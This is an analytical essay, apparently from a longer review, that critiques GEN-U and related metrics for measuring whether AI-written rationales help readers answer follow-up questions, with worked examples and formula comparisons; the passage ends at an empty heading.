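Suppose a model explains its answer to the vitamin C question by writing "Grapefruit is rich in vitamin C. It can make some common medicines dangerous." This is true and supports the right answer as well as the reference rationale does, but it won't help a reader decide whether oranges can be bad for health. A valid rationale can therefore score poorly because it uses different facts from the reference. Comparing a rationale's wording with a reference has the same weakness. Follow-up questions reduce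 this problem, since the wording no longer matters, but they don't remove it.

In another published example, the original question is whether a baby has ever had a moustache, and the follow-up is whether a baby has ever had lanugo, the fine hair that covers a fetus and some newborns. Neither the original question nor the model's rationale mentions lanugo, so GPT-3 probably took it from the reference facts. A rationale about a rare condition that makes infants grow facial hair could answer the original question without helping with the follow-up.

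Joshi and colleagues found that reference rationales helped people with follow-up questions more than the models' rationales did, and they treat this result as an upper bound. Better explanations may account for some of the difference, but some of it comes from how the researchers chose the questions.

The check also favors easy questions, because a question that the reference rationale can answer is often one whose answer it contains. The six worked examples of similar reasoning show this clearly. Four of them ask for little more than a stated fact:

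- whether the Alamo was the site of a major battle in the 19th century, when the facts include a major battle there in 1836
- whether the Ottoman Empire was once Islamic, when the facts give its religion as Sunni Islam
- whether silicon wedding rings are shiny, when the facts mention silicon's natural luster
- whether a Yeti will fail to grasp items, when the facts describe similar animals as able to grasp them

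The other two require the reader to combine two stated facts. For instance, plum trees are deciduous and deciduous trees shed their leaves in autumn, so a plum tree's leaves will fall in autumn. All six are about things the facts mention, although the definition of similar reasoning also allows questions about things they don't.

Several of GPT-3's follow-up questions are just as close to the originals. One original question is whether the boxer Evander Holyfield competed in an Olympics in the western hemisphere, and according to the model's rationale, he competed in the 1984 games in Los Angeles. The follow-up is whether he competed in an Olympics in the United States. A reader who knows where Los Angeles is can answer both questions from the rationale.

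Questions close to the original can also miss false information. A model was asked whether the lead singer of the band Nine Inch Nails is associated with the director David Lynch. It said the singer, Trent Reznor, was a producer of a 1985 Lynch film called "Split". Lynch made no such film, though Reznor did produce the soundtrack of another Lynch film. The follow-up question is whether Reznor is associated with Lynch, so the false claim leads readers to the right answer to both questions. A follow-up about Lynch's films would have been more likely to expose the error.

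Passing such tests shows that a reader found and understood the relevant sentence, but it's weak evidence that the reader could apply the same reasoning to a new case. These questions can also be hard to answer with a model's rationale, which may lack the fact they depend on. This may be why people who had read a model's useful rationale did worse on similar-reasoning questions than on the other two kinds.

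### Questions written for each explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoided favoring a reference rationale by generating the follow-up questions from the explanation being tested. Readers in that study had to predict the AI's answers, but researchers could write questions the same way to test human utility, so the grapefruit rationale would get questions about grapefruit.

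GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were prompted to write ten follow-up questions for each StrategyQA explanation, with answers that a reader could confidently guess from the explanation. People judged that only 53% to 59% of the questions met this standard, depending on which model wrote them. Questions from Polyjuice, an older program that edits a question without using the explanation, met it 56% of the time but were much less varied.

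The disadvantage is that two rationales for the same original question now face different tests. A narrow rationale gets narrow questions and may do as well on them as a broad one does on harder questions. Chen and colleagues therefore measure variety separately. If an explanation has $n$ follow-ups that a reader can answer from it, and $s(q_i, q_j)$ is the similarity of two of them, its *generality* is

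$$1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s(q_i, q_j).$$

The explanation "people don't eat meat" would have higher generality than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it bears on more varied questions, even though it is false. Generality doesn't depend on whether an explanation is true.

A compromise would be to write follow-up questions from several good rationales that use different facts, then test every rationale on all the questions. The rationales would still be compared on the same questions, but no single set of facts would have such a large advantage.

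### Near and far

People don't always agree on whether an explanation lets them predict the AI's answer to another question. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AI explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the AI's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it shows the method of comparing lifespans. Others disagreed because it doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

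Wording is a poor guide to how similar two questions are. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* includes the pair "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?", where changing one word reverses the answer. The paper compares seven ways of making follow-up questions and warns that an explanation's measured usefulness may largely depend on which one is used.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* identifies three mistakes in choosing test cases, one of which is changing too little. Many earlier tests altered one feature at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together. For example, a model that predicts which employees will quit might treat overtime as a warning sign only when pay is low. A test that changed only overtime for well-paid employees would miss this. Near-paraphrases pose a different problem because readers often answer them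 correctly without the explanation, which leaves little room for improvement.

Another mistake is to make irrelevant or incoherent changes, such as inserting random words. Even more careful methods can produce impossible cases. One turned an entry-level employee into an executive but left the salary below $3,000 a month. It also made a cancer patient in her sixties about thirty years younger but still described her as having gone through menopause at 40 or later. A good explanation of the original case may not help with impossible cases like these.

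The remaining mistake is to choose a question so different from the original that it tests outside knowledge. The instructions that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 include an example. According to the explanation, a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the two wouldn't balance on a scale. The follow-up question is whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. The answer is yes, but to work this out a reader needs to know that a bill weighs about 1 gram.

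A reader who has to predict the AI's answer must also guess what the AI believes about dollar bills. In a test of human utility, the reader doesn't have to guess this and only has to answer correctly. But the rationale still gives only half of the necessary information, so it will help only readers who already know the other half. If few readers do, a good rationale will seem almost useless.

Joshi and colleagues' check against the reference rationale should keep out most questions like this. The check biases the test towards certain facts, but without it the test could end up measuring general knowledge. There may be no single right distance between the original question and the similar ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's developers and users should decide which follow-up questions matter to them.

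### Choosing from existing cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes its follow-ups from existing datasets instead of writing new ones. Most of these datasets are tables in which each row describes a person, such as a patient who may have heart disease. The researchers sorted numbers into ranges, turned each row into a short description and measured the distance between two rows $x$ and $x'$ by counting the features that differ:

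$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j].$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and its term is 1 if the two rows differ on that feature and 0 if they don't. A row can serve as a follow-up if the distance is at most 2. One pair describes two married women in their thirties with poorly paid, entry-level sales jobs. The first has a bachelor's degree and has been with the company for up to two years. The second has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. A model predicted that the first would leave soon, mainly because she had joined so recently. A reader of that explanation would expect the model to predict that the second will stay.

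Because the rows already exist, they should rarely contain impossible combinations. The researchers also balanced each set of neighbors between cases with the same true outcome as the original and cases with the opposite one. In a test of whether explanations help people, this would stop readers from doing well by always repeating the original answer.

The employee records are synthetic, and the researchers used a separate procedure to generate a dataset of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They also skipped any row with fewer than ten close neighbors, so the test leaves out unusual people, for whom an explanation may be especially important.

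Counting changed features is also a crude measure of distance. The income data has one age range for everyone from 25 to 54, so a difference between 54 and 55 counts as a change but a difference between 25 and 54 does not. Two changed features are a quarter of the eight in the diabetes data, but less than a sixth of the thirteen in the heart disease data. Still, the count seems to track similarity to some extent, because explanations helped less each time the researchers raised the limit, from one changed feature to three and then to five.

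StrategyQA's questions have no such table of features to count. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses existing questions in another way. It randomly pairs questions about the same passage in SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which people wrote several questions about each Wikipedia passage, to get 1,204 pairs. This pairing doesn't control the distance between questions, since two questions about one passage may share only a topic. The method also suits predicting an AI's answers better than measuring human utility, because readers have the passage in front of them and can often find the correct answer there without a rationale.

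### A worked example

The question about seedless cucumbers shows how follow-ups can range from near to far. Suppose that the rationale is "Entomophobia is a fear of insects. Ordinary cucumber plants need insects to pollinate them. Seedless cucumbers need no pollination." These follow-ups are invented for illustration:

| Follow-up question | Answer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are seedless cucumbers a suitable crop for someone with entomophobia? | yes | the original answer |
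| Do seedless cucumbers need pollination? | no | one stated fact |
| Would ordinary cucumbers suit a gardener with entomophobia? | no | two stated facts, combined |
| Pumpkins need bees to pollinate them. Would they suit a gardener with entomophobia? | no | similar reasoning, with the new fact supplied |
| Would sweetcorn suit a gardener with entomophobia? | yes | similar reasoning, plus the knowledge that wind pollinates sweetcorn |
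| Are cucumbers related to melons? | yes | outside knowledge only |

The pumpkin question avoids the problem with the dollar bill because it supplies the missing fact. But someone who already knows what entomophobia means can answer it without the rationale, so it mainly tests whether the reader has learned that word.

The sweetcorn question could make a good rationale look harmful. Without the rationale, a reader who doesn't know the word "entomophobia" would guess, and might well say yes. After reading the rationale, they might assume that sweetcorn needs insects, as ordinary cucumbers do, and change their answer to no. The rationale is accurate and the reader has understood it, but the test would record a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

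The mix of follow-up questions matters as much as how far each one is from the original. With six follow-ups, a rationale that said only "so the answer is yes" could succeed on four if four were rewordings, but on only one if there was a single rewording. The mix can vary from one original question to the next in Joshi and colleagues' data, so an average over all the follow-ups can hide whether a rationale explains anything or just gives the answer. Separate results for each kind of follow-up would show the difference.

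## How is the score calculated?

GEN-U repeats the before-and-after test that Joshi and colleagues gave to crowdworkers, but with language models as the readers and follow-up questions in place of the original question. To score one rationale, Joshi and colleagues use this procedure:

1. A reader model answers each follow-up question without the rationale.
2. A second reader model answers the same questions with the rationale.
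3. Each follow-up scores 1 if the first reader was wrong and the second was right, 0 if both were right, and −1 if the second was wrong.
4. The most frequent score becomes the rationale's GEN-U.

Let $y_i$ be the correct answer to follow-up $i$, $a_i$ the answer without the rationale and $a_i^r$ the answer with it. Then

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \neq y_i \text{ and } a_i^r = y_i \\ 0 & \text{if } a_i = y_i \text{ and } a_i^r = y_i \\ -1 & \text{if } a_i^r \neq y_i \end{cases}$$

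$$\text{GEN-U} = \operatorname{mode}(s_1, \ldots, s_n).$$

The three values match the labels used in tests on people. In the data Joshi and colleagues released, 1 means a rationale is useful, 0 means unsure and −1 means not useful. This makes GEN-U easy to compare with human utility, but it also has the same weaknesses as those labels.

The researchers made both readers by fine-tuning (further training) T5-base, a small model with about 220 million parameters, on StrategyQA. The second reader gets the follow-up question and the rationale, but not the original question or the AI's answer to it.

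Each crowdworker in the test on people answered both times, but the two readers are separately trained models, so they may disagree about a question for reasons unrelated to the rationale. One way to check would be to give the second reader irrelevant rationales and count how often it still disagreed with the first.

### A worked example

Suppose a rationale has six follow-up questions, and the readers answer them like this:

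| Follow-up | Without the rationale | With the rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | right | 1 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 1 |
| 4 | wrong | right | 1 |
| 5 | right | wrong | −1 |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | −1 |

The most frequent score is 1, so GEN-U is 1. The number of right answers rises from two to four.

If the fourth answer stays wrong instead, the scores become 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, and GEN-U falls from the best possible score to the worst, −1. Yet the rationale still raises the number of right answers, from two to three.

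### Questions that the readers never get right

Part of the reason is that GEN-U, like the labels for people, treats questions answered wrongly both times the same as questions answered correctly only without the explanation. If questions answered wrongly both times scored 0 instead, the scores in the second case would be 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, 0, and GEN-U would be 0.

Joshi and colleagues consider the first answer only when the second is right, for the same reason that they have an unsure label for people. If the second answer is wrong, the rationale didn't lead the reader to the right answer, whatever the reader answered without it. This standard is reasonable if the rationale is supposed to supply everything the reader needs. It's harsh if the reader is too weak to use a good rationale, or if the follow-up question depends on a fact that this rationale omits but an equally good one would include.

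The penalty also means that a GEN-U of 0 isn't neutral. In the example, a blank rationale that changed no answers would score 0 on the two questions the reader already got right and −1 on the other four, so its GEN-U would be −1. If both readers tossed a coin for every answer, about 58% of rationales with six follow-ups would have a GEN-U of −1 and about 13% would have a GEN-U of 1. The rest would be 0 or tied.

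Joshi and colleagues report an average GEN-U of −0.315 for T5-Large's rationales, which means that scores of −1 were more common than scores of 1 by 31.5 percentage points. This doesn't imply that the rationales made the reader less accurate. The crowdworkers' labels for T5-Large give a similar average of −0.29 (the useful share minus the not-useful share), but the two measures could still disagree about individual rationales.

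### Taking the most frequent score

The mode discards the size of the effect. A rationale that corrects all six answers gets a GEN-U of 1, and so does the one in the example, which corrects three and makes one right answer wrong. A GEN-U of 1 always means that accuracy rose, because the corrected answers outnumber all the wrong ones, including any that were right before the rationale was added. But accuracy doesn't necessarily fall when GEN-U is −1, as the second case showed.

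A more serious problem is that the mode treats −1, 0 and 1 as unrelated labels, so a rationale can get a better score by doing more harm. Suppose there are seven follow-ups, and the reader gets four right without help. One rationale corrects the other three and leaves the four right answers unchanged. Its scores are four 0s and three 1s, so its GEN-U is 0. Another rationale corrects the same three but causes the reader to get two of the others wrong. Its scores are three 1s, two 0s and two −1s, so its GEN-U is 1. The median would avoid this reversal, since lowering a score can never raise the median.

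Ties are another difficulty. Suppose that the rationale in the six-question example leaves the fourth answer wrong but the fifth right. The scores are then 0, 1, 1, −1, 0, −1, a three-way tie. The reader gets four questions right, just as in the first case, but GEN-U could be any of its three values.

Joshi and colleagues' definition has no rule for ties, so the result may depend on the software. The Python library SciPy returns the smallest tied value, here −1. Python's own statistics module returns whichever tied value comes first, so the score would depend on the order of the questions. If the three values were equally likely and the follow-ups were independent, 21% of rationales with six follow-ups would have a tie, as would 37% of those with five. An odd number of follow-ups doesn't prevent ties because there are three possible values. Ties are probably rarer in practice, because follow-ups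 to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

### Accuracy gain and room for improvement

The simplest alternative is to subtract the reader's accuracy without the rationale from its accuracy with it:

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}.$$

In the example, $G$ is 2/6 (0.33) if the fourth answer is corrected and 1/6 (0.17) if it stays wrong, so changing one answer now has a small effect on the score. A blank rationale that changes nothing scores 0, and there are no ties to break.

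The accuracy gain also helps separate the effects of GEN-U's penalty and its mode. If researchers kept the penalty but averaged the scores $s_i$ instead of taking their mode, the result would be $G$ minus the share of questions that the readers got wrong both times, which is 0.17 in the first case and −0.17 in the second. The penalty alone therefore makes the second case negative, and the mode turns a modest difference between the cases into the largest possible one.

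A weakness of the accuracy gain is that a reader who starts with high accuracy can't improve much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement, in a measure called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

An NSG of 1 means the reader gets everything right with the explanation, 0 means no improvement, and a negative value means the explanation makes the reader less accurate. In the example, the reader starts with four wrong answers. The net improvement is two answers in the first case, for an NSG of 0.5, and one in the second, for an NSG of 0.25.

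The paper uses NSG to measure simulatability, so it counts a reader's answer as right if it matches the AI's own. The formula works equally well if "right" means correct. For example, explanations by Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, raised readers' average accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This is a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, so the NSG is 36.5%.

The choice of formula can affect which model seems to explain itself better. Explanations by Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 each raised readers' accuracy by 7.4 points, but readers started with higher accuracy for Claude, so its NSG was 28%, compared with 24% for Qwen.

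Physics teachers have used the same formula since the 1990s to measure how much a class learns from a course. Hake's *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* gives the example of a class whose average test score rises from 44% to 63%. The class gains 19 points out of a possible 56, so its normalized gain is 0.34.

Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined the test scores of 4,551 students and concluded that normalized gain favors groups that start with high scores. A class that goes from 50% to 60% has a normalized gain of 0.2, while one that goes from 80% to 90% has a gain of 0.5. The second class did not necessarily learn more than twice as much, since the last few questions students learn to answer may be harder or easier to learn than the rest.

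Dividing by the room for improvement reduces the influence of the reader's starting accuracy but doesn't remove it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the weakest reader improved from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%, so the weakest reader's gain was about two and a half times the strongest reader's. Their NSGs are closer, at 34% and 23%, but the score still depends on who reads the explanations.

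The formula is also unsuitable for scoring a single rationale with a few follow-ups. It treats gains and losses unequally. With six questions, going from two right answers to four gives 0.5, but going from four to two gives −1. If the reader starts with six right answers, the denominator is zero. Nissen and colleagues describe an alternative called normalized change, which uses a different rule for losses and always lies between −1 and 1. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead averages accuracy over many questions before dividing. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of AI study partners for physics students, likewise recommends using class averages, which are almost never perfect at the start.

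Averaging works for comparing models, but it doesn't give each rationale its own score. GEN-U scores each rationale separately, which is necessary if researchers want to use the scores as rewards in training.

### Gain in log-probability

All of these formulas count only whether an answer is right. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a rationale may raise the probability of the right one without making it the model's first choice. If $p_i$ is the probability of the correct answer to question $i$ without the explanation and $p_i^r$ is the probability with it, the average gain in log-probability is

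$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log p_i^r - \log p_i\right).$$

This can't be calculated from right and wrong answers alone, so the table below adds invented probabilities to the worked example. The reader counts as right when the correct answer has a probability above 0.5.

| Follow-up | Without the rationale | With it, fourth answer corrected | With it, fourth answer still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
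| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With natural logarithms, the gain is 0.39 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. The difference is small because the rationale still doubled the probability of the correct fourth answer, from 0.20 to 0.40. The four formulas therefore give quite different impressions of the same change:

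| Formula | Fourth answer corrected | Fourth answer still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-U | 1 | −1 |
| Accuracy gain | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| NSG | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Log-probability gain | 0.39 | 0.33 |

With log-probability, one confident mistake can outweigh everything else. If the probability of the correct fifth answer fell to 0.01 instead of 0.40, the gain in the first case would be −0.22, even though the reader would get the same questions right. Researchers also need access to the model's probabilities to use log-probability. People can say how confident they are, but they don't automatically produce comparable probabilities.

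Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PRIMEX*, used this formula on explanations that people gave for their own opinions. They surveyed 858 US residents, who answered 30 opinion questions about food and medicine, economic inequality, and what America would be like in 2050, and explained nine of their answers. They tested whether a person's explanation of one opinion helps a model predict that person's other opinions. This also tests explanations on similar unseen questions, except that the "correct" answer is whatever the person said.

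Their reader was Mistral 7B, a small language model. In the baseline condition, it got some demographic information about the person and one of the person's opinions. In the other condition, it also got the explanation of that opinion. The average gain was only 0.024, roughly enough to raise a probability from 40% to 41%. Gains for individual explanations ranged from −0.503, which would lower 40% to about 24%, to 0.317, which would raise it to about 55%.

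The most helpful explanations were more than twice as long as the least helpful and closer in wording to the test questions. Some may have helped by mentioning facts directly relevant to another question, as happens when a StrategyQA rationale contains the answer to a follow-up.

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also measured accuracy when the model had all nine explained opinions. Adding the explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 45.2% to 48.1% and Mistral's from 44.4% to 46.2%. Divided by the room for improvement, as in NSG, these gains are about 5% and 3%. In a harder test, the models saw opinions about food and medicine and had to predict opinions on the other two topics. The explanations raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point for either model. This suggests that explanations transfer poorly to distant questions, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the models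 had only three explanations in the harder test.

A log-probability score can also use an explanation of a closely related text as its baseline. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, which studies explanations of what a language model's internal activity represents as it processes a text. They compare the reader's answer after the right explanation with its answer after the explanation of the related text. For example, if the text is "Alice lent Bob a book", the related text might be "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question might be who lent the book. An explanation that mentions only a lent book scores zero, because it doesn't help the reader tell the two texts apart.

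A similar comparison would suit GEN-U. The second reader could answer each follow-up once with the right rationale and once with the rationale for a similar question that has a different answer. The same model would answer both times, so differences between models would no longer affect the result. However, a rationale could then score well only because the other one was misleading, so researchers would still need to test the reader without any rationale. Lek and colleagues separate the benefit of the right rationale from the harm of the misleading one in their analysis.

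### When the reader already knows the answers

The formulas differ most when the reader can answer many of the follow-ups without help. With six follow-ups, the results would be:

| Right without the rationale | Right with it | GEN-U | Accuracy gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | −0.17 | undefined |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

GEN-U is 0 in all three cases, even though the second rationale did some harm and the third corrected every mistake. The accuracy gain distinguishes them. NSG gives the third rationale the maximum score but can't score the other two, because the reader had no room to improve. The log-probability gain can show a change in confidence, but it can't be large and positive if the model was already nearly certain. For example, raising a probability from 0.95 to 0.99 produces a gain of only 0.04.

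A more informative formula can't help much if the reader hardly uses the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as readers and predict how another model would classify texts. On a set of film reviews, the readers gave the correct classification nearly 100% of the time with or without explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues suggest that the readers mostly solved the classification task themselves and made little use of the explanations.

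T5-base was weak enough that Joshi and colleagues' rationales had plenty of room to improve its answers. A current model would know most StrategyQA answers without help, so most rationales would get a GEN-U of 0, even ones that would teach a person something. Researchers could use a weaker reader or leave out the follow-ups that the reader already answers correctly, but leaving them out would hide any cases where a rationale turns a right answer into a wrong one.

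Publishing four counts for each rationale would be more informative: answers that went from wrong to right, answers that went from right to wrong, answers right both times and answers wrong both times. Anyone could then calculate GEN-U, the accuracy gain or NSG from these counts, and see whether a score of −1 came from a harmful rationale or from questions the reader couldn't answer with or without it.

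## How well does the score agree with tests on people?

GEN-U is based on the assumption that a rationale that helps a person with the original question also helps that person with similar ones. Joshi and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA. Crowdworkers answered follow-up questions before and after reading the original question's rationale, which came from one of the three models or from the dataset's reference facts. Five workers answered each item. The researchers grouped the results by the rationale's usefulness for the original question (useful, not useful or unsure).

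Their appendix gives these percentages for the three models combined. The last column subtracts the not-useful figure from the useful one.

| Kind of follow-up | Useful | Not useful | Unsure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | 72.31 | 24.31 | 90.52 | 48.00 |
| Counterfactual | 68.20 | 39.26 | 55.03 | 28.94 |
| Similar reasoning | 45.69 | 38.54 | 71.77 | 7.15 |

People did better with useful rationales than with not-useful ones on every kind of follow-up question. Joshi and colleagues conclude that people's performance on these questions is a good indicator of human utility. But the difference in performance was large only when the follow-up was close to the original question.

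### Accuracy or improvement?

It is unclear whether these percentages are accuracies or changes in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues describe them in the appendix as differences in accuracy before and after the rationale, but they head the table "Generalization Accuracy". The matching figure in the main paper does plot differences, and they point out its negative bars, but the table has no negative numbers.

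The percentages are almost certainly accuracies after reading the rationale rather than improvements. Weighting each label by how common it is gives an average of about 64% for rephrases. This should be close to the 65% of original questions that people answered correctly after reading a rationale, because a rephrase is the same question in new words. An average improvement of 64 points is hardly possible, because people answered at least 47% of the original questions correctly before reading a rationale.

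The assumption behind GEN-U, however, is about improvement. Someone who answers a follow-up correctly after reading the rationale may have already known the answer. This probably explains why accuracy on similar-reasoning follow-ups is highest for unsure rationales, 26 points above useful ones. Joshi and colleagues report less improvement with unsure rationales than with useful ones. Both can be true if people were already at least 26 points more accurate on the follow-ups to unsure rationales before reading the rationales. That is plausible, since "unsure" means that people had already answered the original question correctly without the rationale.

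Improvement is also hard to measure in this study because Joshi and colleagues describe the order of the steps differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, workers first answer the follow-up without the rationale. In the appendix, they first answer the original question, read its rationale and answer again, and only then see the follow-up. If the appendix is right, everyone had read the rationale before answering a follow-up, so the "before" answers already include some of its effect. Readers can't check the order from the released data, because the listed files include the follow-up questions but not people's answers to them.

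### Why similar reasoning is the harder test

The 48-point gap on rephrases is weak evidence of transfer. A rationale counts as not useful when people still answer the original question wrongly after reading it, so they should also get a rewording wrong. If people were perfectly consistent, accuracy on rephrases would be 100% for useful and unsure rationales and 0% for not-useful ones, even if nobody had learned anything they could apply to a different question.

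The rephrased questions are a better check on how reliable the labels are. People got only 72% of them right after reading a rationale labeled "useful", compared with 91% for one labeled "unsure". So more than a quarter of the time, a rationale that had apparently corrected people's answer didn't lead them to the right answer when the question was reworded. Some of those corrections were probably lucky guesses.

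Counterfactuals also depend on the original answer, as the Kremlin question showed. That makes the 55% accuracy for unsure rationales surprisingly low, since people had answered the original question correctly both times. Some people may have repeated their original answer without noticing that the question had changed. Some of the recorded answers may also be wrong, because the researchers assumed that every counterfactual had the opposite answer, which wasn't true of the Yeti example.

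Questions that need similar reasoning are the best test of transfer, because people can't reliably answer them by repeating or reversing the original answer. On these questions the gap is only seven points, and people who had read a useful rationale were right 46% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. They may still have improved, but only if their accuracy was even lower before they read it.

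The gap could also be due to chance. There were 245 useful rationales and about 481 not-useful ones. If each counts as one independent observation, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 7.6 points, slightly more than the gap. Most rationales had more than one follow-up of this kind, which would narrow the margin, but three models wrote rationales for the same questions, which would widen it.

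The combined figure hides large differences between the sources of the rationales. These are the percentages for similar reasoning:

| Source of the rationale | Useful | Not useful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facts | 74.38 | 54.34 | 20.04 |
| GPT-3 | 51.63 | 36.61 | 15.02 |
| T5-3B | 41.93 | 36.77 | 5.16 |
| T5-Large | 43.61 | 42.11 | 1.50 |

The reference facts have an advantage because the researchers kept only follow-ups that those facts could answer. GPT-3's rationales had no such advantage, so their 15-point gap is the best evidence in the study that useful rationales transfer. T5-Large shows almost no gap, perhaps because its useful rationales often suggested the right answer without giving a reason that applied elsewhere. A better rationale contains more that a reader can apply to another question, so the assumption may hold better for today's models than it did for these,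 though we can't tell from this experiment.

Even a real gap wouldn't prove that the rationales caused it. People may do worse on follow-up questions after a not-useful rationale because the whole topic is harder. A fairer test would take only the questions people got wrong at first and compare rationales that led people to the right answer with those that didn't.

### How well GEN-U predicts human utility

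Joshi and colleagues also compared GEN-U directly with the labels from the original test on people and reported a Theil's U of 0.227. This is the most important comparison, because people's original answers can be moderately related to their follow-up answers, and those follow-up answers to a model's, even when the original answers and the model's are unrelated.

Knowing a rationale's GEN-U score removes about 23% of the uncertainty about the label people gave it. This uncertainty is the entropy $-\sum p \log_2 p$, in bits, where $p$ is the share of rationales with each label.

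Joshi and colleagues don't publish a table of how often each score occurred with each label. The two invented cases below each describe 100 rationales, with roughly the published shares of useful, not-useful and unsure ones.

| GEN-U | Case A: useful | Case A: not useful | Case A: unsure | Case B: useful | Case B: not useful | Case B: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
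| 0 | 4 | 6 | 35 | 3 | 6 | 39 |
| −1 | 4 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 19 | 5 |

In both cases, GEN-U reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1.49 bits to 1.15 bits, leaving about 77% of it. This gives a $U$ of 0.23, almost exactly the published value.

In Case A, more than half of the rationales with a GEN-U score of 1 are useful, and about two-thirds of those with a score of −1 are not useful. The score matches the label for 70 of the 100 rationales, while always guessing "unsure" would match 47.

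In Case B, GEN-U works well for identifying unsure rationales but not for separating useful ones from not-useful ones. Among the rationales that aren't unsure, about a third are useful whether the score is 1, 0 or −1. This could happen if the reader model and the crowdworkers found the same questions easy. A high score would then be no evidence that the rationale had helped anyone. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of the two cases is true, but they could from the full table of scores and labels.

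Theil's U also doesn't show the direction of an association. If you swapped the top and bottom rows of Case A, most of the not-useful rationales would score 1 and most of the useful ones −1. The score would match the label for only 43 rationales, but $U$ would still be 0.23. GEN-U seems unlikely to be backwards in this way, but readers have to trust that it isn't.

The usual version of the statistic depends on which category you're trying to predict. *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables* (2025) gives a symmetric version, which divides the shared information by the average of the two entropies. This version is 0 only if the categories are independent, and 1 only if each determines the other. Joshi and colleagues don't say which version they used, but the choice makes almost no difference in Case A, where both round to 0.23.

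They also give no margin of error and don't say how many rationales the figure covers. If it covers 458, one for each test question, and the counts are those in Case A, the 95% margin would be about 0.06 either way. The relationship is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though it could easily be somewhat weaker or stronger than reported.

#### Compared with other measures

The same statistic was 0.035 for whether the model had answered the original question correctly, so GEN-U is clearly the better predictor. The comparison favors GEN-U a little, because a score with three values can carry more information about three labels than a score with two values, right or wrong. Given the models' actual accuracy, the highest $U$ that the two-value score could reach is about 0.65, but this disadvantage is far too small to explain the difference.

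Joshi and colleagues compare 0.227 for GEN-U with 0.041 for the rationale's resemblance to a reference rationale. The first number is Theil's U and the second is a correlation ratio, so dividing them doesn't show that GEN-U is five or six times better. The square of the correlation ratio, about 0.002, is closer in meaning to Theil's U and makes resemblance look even worse.

If each rationale had the same number of follow-ups of each kind, the accuracies in the appendix imply that whether people got a single rephrase right would predict the label with a $U$ of about 0.20, compared with about 0.05 for one similar-reasoning question and 0.02 for one counterfactual. GEN-U combines several follow-ups and also uses the answers without the rationale, so it should do better than any single answer. But given these figures, rephrases, which test transfer least, may account for much of its success.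 Separate results for each kind of follow-up would show whether they do.

No score could reach a $U$ of 1 here, because a second group of crowdworkers would label some rationales differently. A fairer ceiling would be how well one group's labels predict another's. According to the appendix, workers in the follow-up study also answered the original questions before and after reading the rationales, but Joshi and colleagues don't report how well those answers matched the ones from the original test.

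They say that GEN-U correlates better with human utility than the alternatives, but that the correlation is "still low" and a better score would be needed to train models well. A clue that picked the right one of two equally common labels 77% of the time would have the same $U$, 0.227. A score this accurate is useful for comparing large groups of rationales, but not good enough to decide whether a particular rationale will help someone.

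A score that is poor at judging single texts can still rank whole systems correctly, because individual errors tend to average out. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, found this for programs that answer questions in their own words. An automatic score based on overlapping words had a correlation of only 0.31 with people's judgments of one program's individual answers, but its ranking of the programs matched people's well. GEN-U might likewise be better at comparing models than at comparing individual rationales. Joshi and colleagues published average scores only for T5-Large before and after further training, and two averages are too few to check this.

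#### No replication with current models

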